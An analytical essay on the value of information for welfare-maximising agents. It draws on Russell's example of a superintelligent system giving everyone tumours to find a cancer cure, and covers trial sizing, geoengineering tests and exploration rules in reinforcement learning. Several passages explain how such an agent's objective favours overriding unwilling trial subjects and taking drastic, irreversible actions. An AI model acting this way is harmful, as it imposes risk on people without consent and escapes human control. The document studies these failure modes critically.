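# Value of information and drastic experiments by a welfare-maximising agent

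## What is information worth to an agent that maximises welfare?

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better an agent expects to do because it can learn something before it chooses. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a government or a piece of software. When the agent's aim is the welfare of a whole population, one finding can be worth a great deal, since it can guide what happens to everybody for years afterwards. But some things can be learned only by experimenting on the people the agent wants to help. The same calculation can justify a careful medical trial or, with different numbers, a reckless one. People disagree about how often it would justify reckless trials and whether anything would hold the agent back.

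Stuart Russell (2019) gives an extreme case in *Human Compatible*. People ask a future superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read the entire biomedical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds that might work. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour so that it can test the compounds on everyone at once, which is the fastest way to find a cure.

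Given its goal, the system has good reason to hurry. One death every 3.5 seconds comes to about 9 million a year, so a complete cure that arrives a month sooner saves some 750,000 lives. Russell's explanation of what went wrong is that the people who set the goal left out something they cared about, and the best solution to the goal as stated pushed the missing item to an extreme. He pairs the story with another, in which a machine is told to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that does the job but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Unlike the cancer system, this machine does harm by applying its solution rather than by searching for one.

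A system that maximised everyone's welfare, including the health of its test subjects, would not give everyone tumours as in Russell's example. Fatal tumours in eight billion people would equal nearly 900 years of cancer deaths at the present rate, and a far smaller trial would probably find the same cure. But the system would still have a reason to experiment on somebody, and nothing so far determines how many people that should be or how much harm they should bear. The hardest questions come from drastic experiments, which are large in scale, uncertain in outcome and hard or impossible to reverse.

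### Expected welfare

A welfare-maximising agent chooses the action with the highest expected total welfare. To calculate the expected total welfare of an action, the agent multiplies the total welfare in each possible outcome by the probability it assigns to that outcome, then adds up the products.

As Russell (2022) recounts in *If We Succeed*, the theologian and philosopher Antoine Arnauld proposed averaging over outcomes in this way in the seventeenth century, and Daniel Bernoulli later replaced money with an inner quantity that he called utility. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One axiom is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Economists apply the same approach to the welfare of groups, and designers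 of reinforcement learning systems apply it to systems that learn from experience how to collect as much expected reward over time as they can.

Adding up welfare across people also assumes that one person's gain and another's loss can be measured on a common scale. Russell counts such comparisons among the open research problems for any machine whose actions affect more than one person. The calculations that follow assume a common unit.

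### One million people and an untested programme

Suppose an agent is considering a new health programme, which nobody has tried, for a population of one million. The agent has two world-models, or hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions, and thinks them equally likely. The programme raises each person's welfare by 1 unit under one model and lowers it by 1.2 units under the other.

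The agent declines if it has no way to learn more, because the average effect is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.1 per person, or −100,000 for the population, while doing nothing yields 0.

Now let the agent first try the programme on 10,000 people, and suppose that the trial settles the matter beyond doubt. The subjects expect to lose 0.1 units each, 1,000 units in all. Half the time the result is good, and the agent extends the programme to the other 990,000 people for a gain of 990,000. The other half of the time it stops. The trial is therefore worth

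−1,000 + 0.5 × 990,000 = 494,000 units.

The agent would have turned the programme down as a bad bet. Being able to stop makes it worth nearly half a unit per person in the population, even though the programme itself is no better than before.

The general formula is:

value of information = expected value of the best action chosen after the observation − value of the best action chosen now

In symbols, this is E[max over a of E(W | a, o)] − max over a of E(W | a), where W is total welfare, a is an action and o is what the agent observes. In the first term, the agent observes before it picks its best action, so it can pick a different one for each observation. In the second, it has to pick a single action for both world-models. If getting the information doesn't reduce welfare, the first term can't be smaller than the second, since the agent can ignore what it learns. A trial does reduce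 welfare, and the −1,000 is that loss.

Russell makes a closely related point about machines that are unsure what people want. If the uncertainty can never go away, the machine loses nothing by pursuing the average of the possible goals. But once it can get more evidence, averaging gives the wrong answer. Likewise, an agent that reduced its two world-models of the programme to "−0.1 per person" would no longer have a reason to run the trial.

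An agent explores when it tries something in order to learn about it, and exploits when it takes the option that looks best on present evidence. A trial followed by a decision explores first and then exploits. The usual measure of how well an agent balances the two is regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy in hindsight. Someone who knew whether the programme was good or bad would give it to everyone if it were good and to no one if it were bad, for an average of 500,000 units.

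| Policy | Welfare if good | Welfare if bad | Expected welfare | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Give it to everyone at once | 1,000,000 | −1,200,000 | −100,000 | 600,000 |
| Trial on 10,000, then decide | 1,000,000 | −12,000 | 494,000 | 6,000 |

The cautious first policy of declining harms nobody, but it forgoes a million units in half of the cases. The trial cuts expected regret from 500,000 to 6,000 by imposing up to 12,000 units of harm on people who would otherwise have suffered none. Both the reduction in regret and the harm matter for what follows, but a welfare-maximising agent considers only their sum.

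The value of information depends heavily on what the agent already believes. If it gives the programme only a 1% chance of being good, the trial's expected harm to its subjects is 11,780 units and its expected benefit to the rest of the population is 9,900, so the agent should skip it. If it is 99% sure that the programme is good, it would go ahead without a trial, and conclusive evidence would help only in the unlikely case that the programme is bad. Information is worth most when the agent is close to indifferent between going ahead and declining, which here means a probability of about 54.5% that the programme is good. At that point, free and conclusive evidence would be worth about 545,000 units.

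The trial's value also depends on population size. The same trial on 10,000 people breaks even in a population of 12,000. Above that, each additional person who could benefit adds half a unit to its value, while the subjects' losses stay the same.

### Information that changes no decision

The value of information is different from the amount of it. Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, whether or not it changes any decision. Its units are bits or nats, which differ only in the base of the logarithm. An agent gains one bit when it learns which of two equally likely possibilities is true, as it does in the trial on 10,000 people.

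The trial's single bit is worth 494,000 units, but a larger amount of information can be worth nothing. For example, suppose an old chronicle numbers its years from an unknown starting point, and the agent considers 1,024 starting years equally likely. An inscription that identifies the starting year gives the agent 10 bits and changes its beliefs about when every event in the chronicle took place. If nothing the agent might do depends on those dates, the value of the information is zero.

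An agent built to seek information for its own sake would dig up the inscription. A welfare-maximising agent would leave it in the ground unless it expected the dates to be useful for some later choice. This exception could apply widely, because an agent with a long future can imagine a use for almost anything. A welfare-maximising agent doesn't value experiments in themselves, but there is also no upper limit on how much welfare it would give up to learn a single bit, since the bit is worth more the more welfare depends on the answer.

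### What the arithmetic leaves out

Real trials are seldom conclusive. Suppose this one gives the right result 80% of the time, whether the programme is good or bad. After a favourable result, the agent expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.56 units per person and goes ahead. After an unfavourable one, it stops. The trial is now worth −1,000 + 0.5 × 0.56 × 990,000 = 276,200 units. This is still more than half of its earlier value, although its information gain has dropped from 1 bit to about 0.28.

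If the trial were only 54% accurate, even a favourable result would leave the expected effect just below zero, so the agent would decline regardless of the result. The trial would shift the agent's beliefs slightly but change no decision, and the subjects would still expect to lose 1,000 units. A trial is worth running only if its evidence is good enough to overturn the choice the agent would otherwise make. An agent that overrates the quality of its trials will therefore run some that do harm without any benefit.

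The table also assumes that a failed trial ends when the agent stops it, so the 12,000 units of harm fall only on the 10,000 subjects and the other 990,000 people are unaffected. That may be reasonable for a pill, but it is a poor assumption for an engineered microbe that can spread, or for Russell's ocean catalyst, where a modest test could change conditions for everyone. A trap is a state from which the agent cannot get back to the options it had before, and many of the guarantees in learning theory for exploring agents hold only if there are no traps.

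An expected-welfare calculation can account for a trap only if one of the agent's world-models contains it, with roughly the right probability. If the trial carries a 1% chance of a lasting loss of 50 units for each of the million people, the expected loss is 500,000 units. That is slightly more than the 494,000 the trial was worth, so an agent that models the trap correctly calls off the trial. If none of its world-models contains the trap, the agent still values the trial at 494,000 units. Russell contrasts this situation with that of self-driving cars, whose failures mostly have local effects. Engineers can anticipate many of those failures and discover others in simulators or over millions of test miles with professional drivers ready to take over. Russell writes that there are "no simulators and no do-overs" for superintelligent systems whose actions can affect the whole world.

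The formula also leaves out consent, giving the same 494,000 whether the 10,000 subjects volunteered, did not know they were in a trial, or were forced to take part. Arguably, everyone has a reason to agree before the subjects are chosen, because each member of the population can expect 0.494 units from a policy of drawing 10,000 names by lot and running the trial, and nothing from a policy of declining. This is a serious argument, but it is much weaker once the names are known. A subject then expects −0.1, while a bystander, who will get the programme only if it works, expects +0.5. A selected person who cares mainly about their own welfare would want to drop out and let somebody else be tested. If enough people try to drop out, the agent must either lose the trial or override them, and with nearly half a million units at stake, its objective favours overriding them.

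Human researchers have reasoned similarly. Today I Found Out's *Injecting People with Cancer Without Their Consent*, an article on a popular-history website, recounts how the physician Chester Southam had patients injected with foreign cancer cells to study their immune response, without telling them what the injections contained. He expected no lasting harm, and he thought that telling the patients would distress them and might slightly alter the results. Three physicians protested and took the matter to the New York State Board of Regents. The state's attorney general, Louis Lefkowitz, called for the suspension of Southam's medical licence.

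Southam's defence was a simple expected-welfare calculation. He judged that the experiment would do negligible harm to the subjects and give everyone else useful knowledge, and he counted disclosure as a drawback. Lefkowitz appealed to every person's inalienable right to decide what happens to their own body. A welfare-maximising agent can count the distress an involuntary trial causes, and the trust it destroys, as further losses, but Lefkowitz's objection would stand even if those losses were zero.

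## When is a large trial worth more than a small one?

A trial like that of the untested health programme is worth more in a larger population. A larger population also justifies a larger trial, but the agent learns less from each new subject than from the one before. So it doesn't follow that an agent responsible for everyone on Earth should experiment on much of the Earth, as Russell's cancer system did.

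### The square-root rule

Suppose an agent tests a treatment on n people and then decides whether to give it to a population of N. Its estimate of the average effect will typically be off by an amount proportional to 1/√n. An error of that size leads to the wrong decision only if the true effect is about that close to zero, and the chance of this is also roughly proportional to 1/√n. When the agent does choose wrongly, the two options are nearly as good as each other, so the loss per person is again roughly proportional to 1/√n. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected cost of about aN/n for the whole population, where a is a constant. If each subject costs b, the total is

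aN/n + bn.

One more subject costs b and saves about aN/n². The two are equal, and the total is lowest, when

n = √(aN/b).

If a and b are equal, the best trial for a population of 10,000 has 100 subjects, or 1% of the population. For 10 billion people, it has 100,000 subjects, or 0.001%. The trial is only a thousand times larger for a population a million times larger. For the best trial to include even 1% of 10 billion people, a would have to be a million times b. That would require very noisy results, a very small loss per subject, or both.

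The rule comes from work on clinical trials. In *Choosing sample size for a clinical trial using decision analysis*, Cheng, Su and Berry (2003) studied the choice between two treatments that either succeed or fail. When a trial has two stages, the best size for the first stage is of the order of √N, whether or not doctors already know how well one of the treatments works. An agent that can expand a trial later has less reason to start with a large one. With three stages and one known treatment, the best first stage in their numerical results was about the cube root of N, which, leaving out constants, would be about 2,150 people for a population of 10 billion.

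*Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) extends the square-root result to many other kinds of outcome, and to any measure of benefit that rises smoothly with a treatment's effectiveness. It assumes that trial subjects do no better on average than people who get the preferred treatment after the trial. If they did better, the best plan would be to keep the trial going forever.

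In the simplest example, there are 100 patients, the standard treatment works half the time, and every success rate for the new one is equally likely. The best trial then has 9 subjects. A more realistic example is a vaccine against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, a bacterial infection, for the 108,000 Navajo children born over 20 years. The best trial gives 3,162 children the vaccine and 1,585 a placebo, about 4.4% of the population, and leads to an expected 417 infections. With the same prior beliefs, vaccinating every child without a trial would lead to an expected 540.

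In one example from Stallard and colleagues, a conventional trial of 704 people would be the right size for a population of a little over 100,000. Under the square-root rule, a population of eight billion would need a trial of about 200,000, which is huge but only 0.0025% of humanity. The best trials in their model also allow more false positives than regulators usually would. In one case there is a 39% chance of adopting a treatment that merely breaks even, because that mistake does no net harm.

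The rule also holds when the agent counts future people. If a better treatment might replace the current one at any time, N is the expected number of patients treated before that happens. An agent whose findings will guide the treatment of a trillion people wants a trial ten times as large as it would for 10 billion.

If the population is small enough, it may be best to run no trial. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* models a new treatment that looks promising from the outset. In that model, the best policy for a population of fewer than about 3,000 patients is to approve the treatment on existing evidence. For larger populations, the best trial size grows roughly with the square root of the population size.

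### Rare harms, shared effects and costly delay

A trial sized by the square-root rule can easily miss a rare harm. If a treatment harms each subject with probability p, the chance that none of n subjects is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the agent needs about 3/p subjects for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once.

Suppose a treatment raises everyone's welfare by 1 unit but also lowers the welfare of one person in 10,000 by 20,000 units. Its average effect is −1 unit per person, yet 99% of trials with 100 subjects would show only benefits. The agent would need about 30,000 subjects to have a good chance of seeing the harm at least once.

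Even 30,000 people are enough only if the harm is unmistakably caused by the treatment. If 1% of people get the same illness anyway, about 4 million people must have the treatment before the extra cases exceed two standard deviations of chance variation.

This is a strong argument for large trials, but not for trials on everyone. The number 3/p depends on how rare the harm is, not on the size of the population. A larger population makes rarer harms worth looking for, since more people would suffer them. But the agent could look for them while extending a promising treatment to increasingly large groups, who would have received it anyway. As long as the harm affects only the people treated and shows up quickly, the agent can stop before treating everyone.

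Other effects appear only when nearly everyone takes part. A vaccine can end an epidemic only if enough people have it. An agent that pays a few families a monthly income learns little about what would happen to rents if every family got one. For questions like these, the size of a trial should be measured by the number of separate towns or markets in it, not the number of people, and an agent can often learn a lot by trying a policy in a few towns or markets. It can't do this with the global atmosphere, because there is only one, which it can compare only with the atmosphere's own past and with computer models.

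Costly delay is probably the best argument for something like Russell's experiment. Recall that cancer kills about 9 million people a year. Suppose that a test of a cure requires 10,000 person-years of observation and that each subject has a 1% chance of dying from it. With n subjects, the test takes 10,000/n years. Adding the deaths among the subjects to the deaths from cancer during the wait gives

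0.01n + 9,000,000 × 10,000/n.

Total deaths are lowest with 3 million subjects, when the test kills about 30,000 people and cancer kills another 30,000 before the test ends. The only benefit these figures include is an earlier answer, and an agent that maximised welfare would accept the deaths from the test to get it.

The test in this calculation would last just over a day, which is too short for any doctor to tell whether a tumour had gone for good. If the agent has to watch each subject for at least a year, 10,000 subjects provide all the person-years it needs, and the trial would kill about 100 people. Adding more subjects would kill more people without making the cure available any sooner. So urgency favours a large trial only to the extent that more subjects produce an earlier answer.

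### A little information can be worth nothing

The square-root rule applies once a trial is large enough to be useful. But the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value.

A tiny trial, like the earlier one that was only 54% accurate, can't overturn a clear preference for one action. As a trial grows, its value stays flat at first, then rises as the evidence becomes strong enough to change decisions, and finally levels off as the remaining errors become small. A trial half the size of a worthwhile one may therefore have no value, and an agent choosing between a tiny trial and a much larger one may be right to choose the larger.

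Whether the flat part exists depends on the agent's other options. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2026) describes a doctor deciding whether to put a patient's injured hand in a cast. A sprain and a break are equally likely, and if the only options are a cast or nothing, the doctor benefits from any information. If she can also prescribe gentle exercises, a reasonable compromise when the diagnosis is unclear, information that barely changes the probabilities becomes worthless because she would prescribe the exercises either way. Similarly, a safe middle option can remove an agent's reason for running small trials, while a large trial may still be worthwhile.

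Radner and Stiglitz's result requires both that the agent has a clear preference and that every possible result of a tiny trial changes its beliefs only slightly. If a test usually shows nothing but has a small chance of settling the question completely, doubling that chance doubles the test's value, so the value curve has no flat part. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, point out that the theorem effectively assumes a limit on how large the effects can be, and cite Chade and Schlee's earlier argument that its assumptions can be restrictive.

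### Testing solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying tiny particles into the stratosphere. It may be the best real example of a system where small trials could be useless.

In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that nobody could test stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the Earth with a cloud of reflective particles, short of full-scale use. They had two main reasons. A brief test in clean air wouldn't show how well a permanent cloud would work, because new material injected into an existing cloud makes the particles already there grow larger, and larger particles reflect less sunlight. The effect of a small injection on the climate would also be lost among ordinary variations in the weather. A measurable signal would take a large injection, kept up for about a decade, which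 might reduce the summer rains in Africa and Asia.

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied to the second reason. They ran a climate model for a total of 6,000 simulated years, in twelve simulations with the Sun's output rising and falling at regular intervals. Then they compared the climate's response with its natural variability. They describe the precision of a test by the formula

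relative error = 1/(s × u × √T),

where T is the length of the test in years and u is the strength of the forcing, the change in absorbed sunlight in watts per square metre. For comparison, offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would take about 3.7 watts. The signal-to-noise ratio, s, is the response to one watt divided by the natural variability, for a test of one year. The table gives their values of s and the test lengths that follow from the formula.

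| What the test measures | Signal-to-noise ratio | Years to 50% error at 1 watt | Years to 50% error at 0.5 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 23 |
| Rainfall over all land | 0.66 | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature in the Indian subcontinent | 0.33 | 37 | 147 |
| Rainfall in the Indian subcontinent | 0.27 | 55 | 219 |

Halving either the forcing or the acceptable error quadruples the time a test needs, which is why MacMynowski and colleagues estimate that measuring the global temperature response to within about 25% would take around 20 years at one watt per square metre. Ruling out an extreme response is easier. A ten-year test at 0.4 watts per square metre, about a tenth of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, could show with 90% confidence that the temperature response was no more than 1.5°C above the estimate.

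We can learn about a strong intervention from a weak test only if the response is roughly proportional to the forcing. In the model, the global response was roughly proportional, but local responses varied. When the forcing was four times stronger, the local temperature response per watt stayed within 25% of its original value over more than two-thirds of the Earth's surface, while the rainfall response per watt stayed within that range over only about a third.

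A short test also can't reveal feedbacks that take many decades, such as changes in ocean circulation. A rapidly varying test has different effects from steady use. In the model, the change in Indian rainfall for a given change in global temperature was up to seven times larger with a two-year cycle than in the long run. At the scale of a few hundred kilometres, detecting a change in temperature with 95% confidence would take more than 50 years over most of the planet, even at one watt.

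I think the reply succeeds against the strongest form of the claim, since a decade of much weaker forcing would teach us something useful about the climate. But it doesn't affect the argument about particle growth, because MacMynowski and colleagues varied the sunlight directly and treated particle behaviour as a separate question. They also acknowledge that a test strong enough to detect globally could fairly be called "sub-scale deployment". Such a test would still have everyone as its subjects, though at a smaller dose.

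More recent work is mostly about how soon people could detect the effects of an actual deployment. MacMartin, Wang and colleagues (2019) simulated one that held warming to 1.5°C. The change in global rainfall exceeded the noise after 11 years, but in many regions the changes in temperature and rainfall were still within the noise at the end of the century.

Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, tested whether an observer could tell which of five injection strategies was in use when all five aimed at the same global temperature. Their statistical classifier could do so reliably only 8 to 14 years after injection started. At its best, it identified the right strategy 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also cite studies of easier questions, in which classifiers could detect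 that a deployment was happening within about a decade, and could distinguish injections at seven different latitudes, without a shared temperature target, within about two years.

Observing the particles takes much less material than producing a large cooling. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) estimates that a cooling of about 2.5 watts per square metre would take some 17 million tonnes of material in the stratosphere and a fleet of around 2,000 aircraft. But satellites that measure sunlight passing through the edge of the atmosphere can detect a haze no thicker than the natural background. Robock made a similar point on a mailing list, writing that instruments could detect the cloud itself at a much smaller scale than its effect on the Earth's energy balance.

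As of 2026, the dispute has narrowed but is not settled. Small experiments can answer some questions about particles. Questions about the global climate take about a decade of substantial forcing to answer, and questions about a particular region's rainfall may take longer than a human lifetime. The last two estimates come from models, which are part of what a test would examine.

An agent that maximises welfare can run a weak test for a long time or a strong one for a short time. For a given precision, doubling the forcing cuts the time to a quarter. Total harm then halves if the harm per year is proportional to the forcing, stays the same if it grows with the square of the forcing, and doubles if it grows with the cube. An agent that expects mild, proportional damage should therefore prefer a short, strong test, while one that expects damage to grow with the cube should prefer a long, weak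 one. Urgency would strengthen the case for a large dose, and the possibility of crossing some threshold in the climate would weaken it.

### Many small trials or a few large ones

So far the agent has had one treatment to test. When there are thousands of candidates and a limited number of subjects, it also has to decide how many subjects to assign to each treatment.

Azevedo and colleagues studied this question for technology companies, which often give a new version of a product to a random group of users and compare them with everybody else. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2019) concludes that a company should run a few large tests if most of its gains come from typical ideas, and many small ones if most come from rare and unpredictable successes.

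Small tests can be worth more than large ones when a few huge improvements account for most of the total gain, because large effects are easy to detect. The noise in a test falls with the square root of the number of users, so an idea with ten times the effect needs only a hundredth as many users to stand out equally clearly. Small tests will miss modest improvements, but these add little to the total, and the saved users can go to testing more ideas, any of which might be huge.

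Under their main assumptions, the answer depends on whether the distribution of effects has a finite third moment, which is the average of the cubed size of the effect. If it is finite, the value of a test is flat at first, as in Radner and Stiglitz's result, and small tests are a waste. In a distribution with very fat tails, extreme values are common enough to make that average infinite, and the first few users are then the most valuable.

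To find out which case applied in practice, Azevedo and colleagues analysed about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which typically ran for a week with an average of about 20 million users each. The tails were so fat that even the second moment appeared to be infinite. They concluded in their 2018 draft that the average test was larger than it needed to be, and that testing more ideas with fewer users each would raise the gains almost in proportion to the number of ideas. Bing could test 20% more ideas just by no longer screening out proposals in advance.

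This is good evidence that high stakes don't always call for large trials. Bing's experiments were already enormous, and the potential gains from rare successes were a reason to shrink them. The same might be true of drugs or social programmes if a few of them are far better than the rest, but we can't infer whether they are from the distribution of effects in one search engine.

The model also leaves out most of what makes drastic experiments worrying. It ignores gains and losses during the test, assuming they are tiny compared with those after a company adopts an idea. That makes sense for a search page, which the company can change back, but not for a toxic drug. Fat tails can also include rare disasters. A small test limits the damage if the harm stays with its subjects, but if a disaster can spread, each additional idea tested could start one.

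Small trials can also add up to a large experiment. Azevedo and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed number of available users among trials, but an agent that can recruit as many subjects as it likes doesn't face that limit. Russell's system had millions of compounds to try, and testing one million of them on 100 people each would take 100 million subjects. Each trial would be modest by the standards of the square-root rule. Whether the agent ran them all would depend on how good it expected the next compound to be.

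## How do optimism and exploration bonuses favour drastic options?

To calculate the value of each test, an agent with millions of compounds to test would have to work out every result the test might have, what it would do after each one, and what it could learn next. Nobody can do this exactly except for small problems, so designers of learning systems use simpler rules. A popular one is optimism under uncertainty, which means treating each option as if it were as good as the evidence still allows.

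*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) gives the example of an agent that will play a thousand games of Pac-Man. The agent should be willing to waste a few games on learning, but planning a thousand games ahead takes far too much computation, so it plans only to the end of the current game. Within a single game, trying something that looks worse is seldom worthwhile, but optimism gives the agent a reason to try it.

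### Upper confidence bounds

The simplest setting for these rules is the multi-armed bandit, a name that comes from a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each period, the agent picks one option and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published the standard upper-confidence-bound rule in 2002. It works like this:

1. Try every option once.
2. For each option, take the average payoff so far and add a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that option. The sum is the option's index.
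3. Choose the option with the highest index, record the payoff, and go back to step 2.

The bonus is a margin of error. If the payoffs are independent, the chance that an option's true average is above its index after t periods is at most 1/t⁴, which is one in a trillion after 1,000 periods. The margin shrinks as the agent tries the option more often, but it grows very slowly with time, so the agent eventually returns to options it has neglected.

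Suppose an agent has spent 1,000 periods on three policies, with welfare measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Average welfare | Times tried | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established policy | 0.60 | 900 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Modest pilot | 0.55 | 96 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Drastic programme | 0.20 | 4 | 1.86 | 2.06 |

The agent chooses the drastic programme, which has had by far the worst results. The programme's index of 2.06 is more than twice the highest possible payoff, but the programme would still rank first if its index were capped at 1. If the averages stay as they are, the agent will run the programme about 23 more times before it tries anything else. By the time it returns to the established policy, it will have run the drastic programme about 48 more times, losing roughly 19 units of welfare, and the pilot about 370 more times, losing roughly 18.

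This behaviour is sensible in a bandit problem. *DORA Explorer* (2026), a paper on exploration by language models, describes the bandit as a process with a single state. The agent's actions therefore cannot change which options it has next. A bad try loses at most 1 unit and leaves the same three policies available. If the drastic programme is as good as its index suggests, the agent has made a valuable discovery. If not, the index falls and the agent tries the programme less often. For an option whose true average is 0.4 below the best, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer's theorem limits the expected number of tries to about 700 in a million periods.

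But the bonus depends only on t and n. A fourth policy that had also averaged 0.20 over four tries would have the same index as the drastic programme, even if the worst possible outcome were a wasted month for the fourth policy and a famine for the programme.

Making the worst case worse can even raise the bonus. The formula assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, and if they can vary more widely, the designer has to widen the margin of error in proportion. If the drastic programme's payoff could fall as low as −9, its range would be ten times as wide and its bonus would be 18.6 instead of 1.86. (An agent that subtracted the margin of error instead of adding it would rank the three policies in the opposite order.)

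The rule favours options the agent knows little about, and these need not be drastic. New wording on a clinic's appointment letters would get the same bonus of 1.86 if the agent had tried it four times. Drastic options tend to do well under the rule because they usually have short track records. A government can run a hundred small pilots in the time it takes to run one national programme, and under the rule a pilot and a national programme each count as one try.

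### Bonuses for rarely visited states

In most problems, the agent's actions also change its situation, or state. Designers can then attach the bonus to states instead of options. A common bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state and β is a constant. If β is 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The agent counts these bonuses when it plans ahead, so it will pass through familiar states to reach one it has never visited.

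This gives drastic actions a further advantage. A modest pilot leaves the world much as it was, so the agent returns to states it has seen many times. A programme that rebuilds an economy or alters the atmosphere leads to a long series of states that nobody has seen, and each one comes with a full bonus. The agent collects these bonuses even if the new states are bad.

Such bonuses work well in a maze because the agent can walk back from any room, loses only a little time on a wrong turn, and eventually runs out of new rooms. None of this is guaranteed when the agent experiments on a society.

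### Acting on the best case

Sunehag and Hutter extend optimism to environments of any kind. Their agent starts with a finite set of world-models. In the simplest version, the models make definite predictions and one of them is true. The agent then does the following:

1. For each remaining world-model, find the policy that would do best if that model were true.
2. Find the model that promises the most, and follow the best policy for it.
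3. Cross out every model that the observations contradict. If the chosen model is among them, go back to step 1.

The optimistic agent picks the policy π with the highest max_ν V(π, ν), where V(π, ν) is the value of π under the world-model ν. A Bayes-optimal agent would instead average V(π, ν) over the models, weighting each by its probability.

As long as the chosen model isn't ruled out, the agent gets exactly the rewards it predicts, and no other remaining model predicts higher ones. The true model is among those remaining, so the agent is doing as well as it can. When the chosen model's predictions fail, the agent discards it. With ten models, this can happen at most nine times, because the true model is never ruled out. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, Sunehag and Hutter's theorem implies that the agent's policy will fall short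 of the best available by more than one unit in at most about 207 periods.

"The best available" means the best the agent can do from wherever it has ended up. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent could satisfy this sort of guarantee by destroying itself, because nothing it did afterwards would count as a mistake. Their guarantees are most meaningful when the agent can always recover. If the environment contains traps, sufficiently thorough exploration will lead the agent into them.

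A row of six positions illustrates the case for optimism. The agent starts at the left end, where it gets 0 per period. It gets −1 at each of the next four positions. At the far end it gets either +1 or −1, depending on which of two world-models is true. A Bayesian agent that isn't patient enough will never go there to find out, even if the reward is +1.

If the two models are equally likely, the trip raises expected reward only if each period counts for at least 93% as much as the one before. An optimistic agent assumes that the reward is +1, so it makes the trip whenever that figure is at least 84%. Between 84% and 93%, it makes the trip even though doing so lowers expected reward across the two models.

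In the earlier health programme example, an optimist acts as if the programme raises each person's welfare by 1 unit. If that were true, treating a million people at once would yield a million units, the same as running a trial on 10,000 people and then treating everyone else. If the trial causes any delay or costs anything to run, the optimist therefore skips it and treats everyone. Its expected regret is then 600,000 units, compared with 6,000 if it ran the trial first.

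This agent skips the trial because, in the model it acts on, there is nothing to find out. Its recklessness doesn't come from wanting to learn. It discovers that the programme is harmful only after giving it to a million people. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that an optimistic agent finds out whether an option is as good as it expected, but not how bad the option is.

They still prefer optimism to rules that seek out uncertainty directly. Suppose one option will return between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. During phases of pure exploration, some algorithms would choose the first option because it is more uncertain, even though its best case is worse than the other's worst case. An optimist would never do this. But it would choose an option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85 over the one that returns between 0.7 and 0.8. If every value in each range is equally likely, that means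 accepting an average of 0.525 instead of 0.75.

Sunehag and Hutter agree that this choice breaks the usual axioms for maximising expected utility. They defend it as one choice in a long series, since what the agent learns early can help it earn more later. This is a good reason to try an unfamiliar restaurant, but a much weaker one for a drastic experiment, which might end the series or make every later choice worse.

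### Comparing the bonus with the value of information

An agent that calculated the value of information would treat the three policies differently. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that the drastic programme would average 0.80 in the long run and a 95% chance that it would average 0.20, and that 20 more tries would show which average is right. The programme's expected payoff is 0.23 per try, which is 0.37 less than the established policy's, so the 20 tries would reduce the expected total payoff by 7.4 units. If the programme does average 0.80, switching to it would gain 0.20 per period. Because the chance of this is 5%, the expected gain is 0.01 for each period that remains after the tries.

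The experiment is therefore worth running only if more than 740 periods remain. With a million periods to go, the agent should run it, as the upper-confidence-bound rule recommends. With 100 to go, it should stay with the established policy. The index is 2.06 in both cases because the formula includes elapsed time but not remaining time.

The index also doesn't depend on whether what the agent learns could change a decision. Suppose a law will end the drastic programme next month regardless of its results. The value of learning more about the programme is then close to zero, but the bonus is as large as before.

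### Information gain and the noisy television

Some agents explore in order to gain information. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe one that they call Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. They define information gain as

Σ (new probability of a world-model) × log(new probability / old probability),

added up over all the world-models. For the conclusive health trial, this comes to log 2, or one bit, as before.

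Most of the time, Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward by its own beliefs. Occasionally it takes a step of an "expedition", a plan of one or more steps that it expects to be as informative as possible. The chance of taking such a step is proportional to the information it expects from the expedition, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m+1)) for an expedition of m steps. This is 1/2 for one step, 1/12 for two and 1/36 for three. Inq starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it gradually runs out of things to learn and explores less. Cohen and colleagues prove that its performance then approaches the best possible, provided it doesn't keep becoming more farsighted.

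Inq ignores welfare when it picks an expedition. In the health example, a trial on 10,000 people and immediate treatment for a million both yield one bit of information, so an agent that considered only information gain would be indifferent between them. If the smaller trial were inconclusive, the larger one would yield more information and the agent would prefer it, regardless of the harm. But once the answer is certain, more subjects add no information, so the agent has no reason to enlarge its experiments further.

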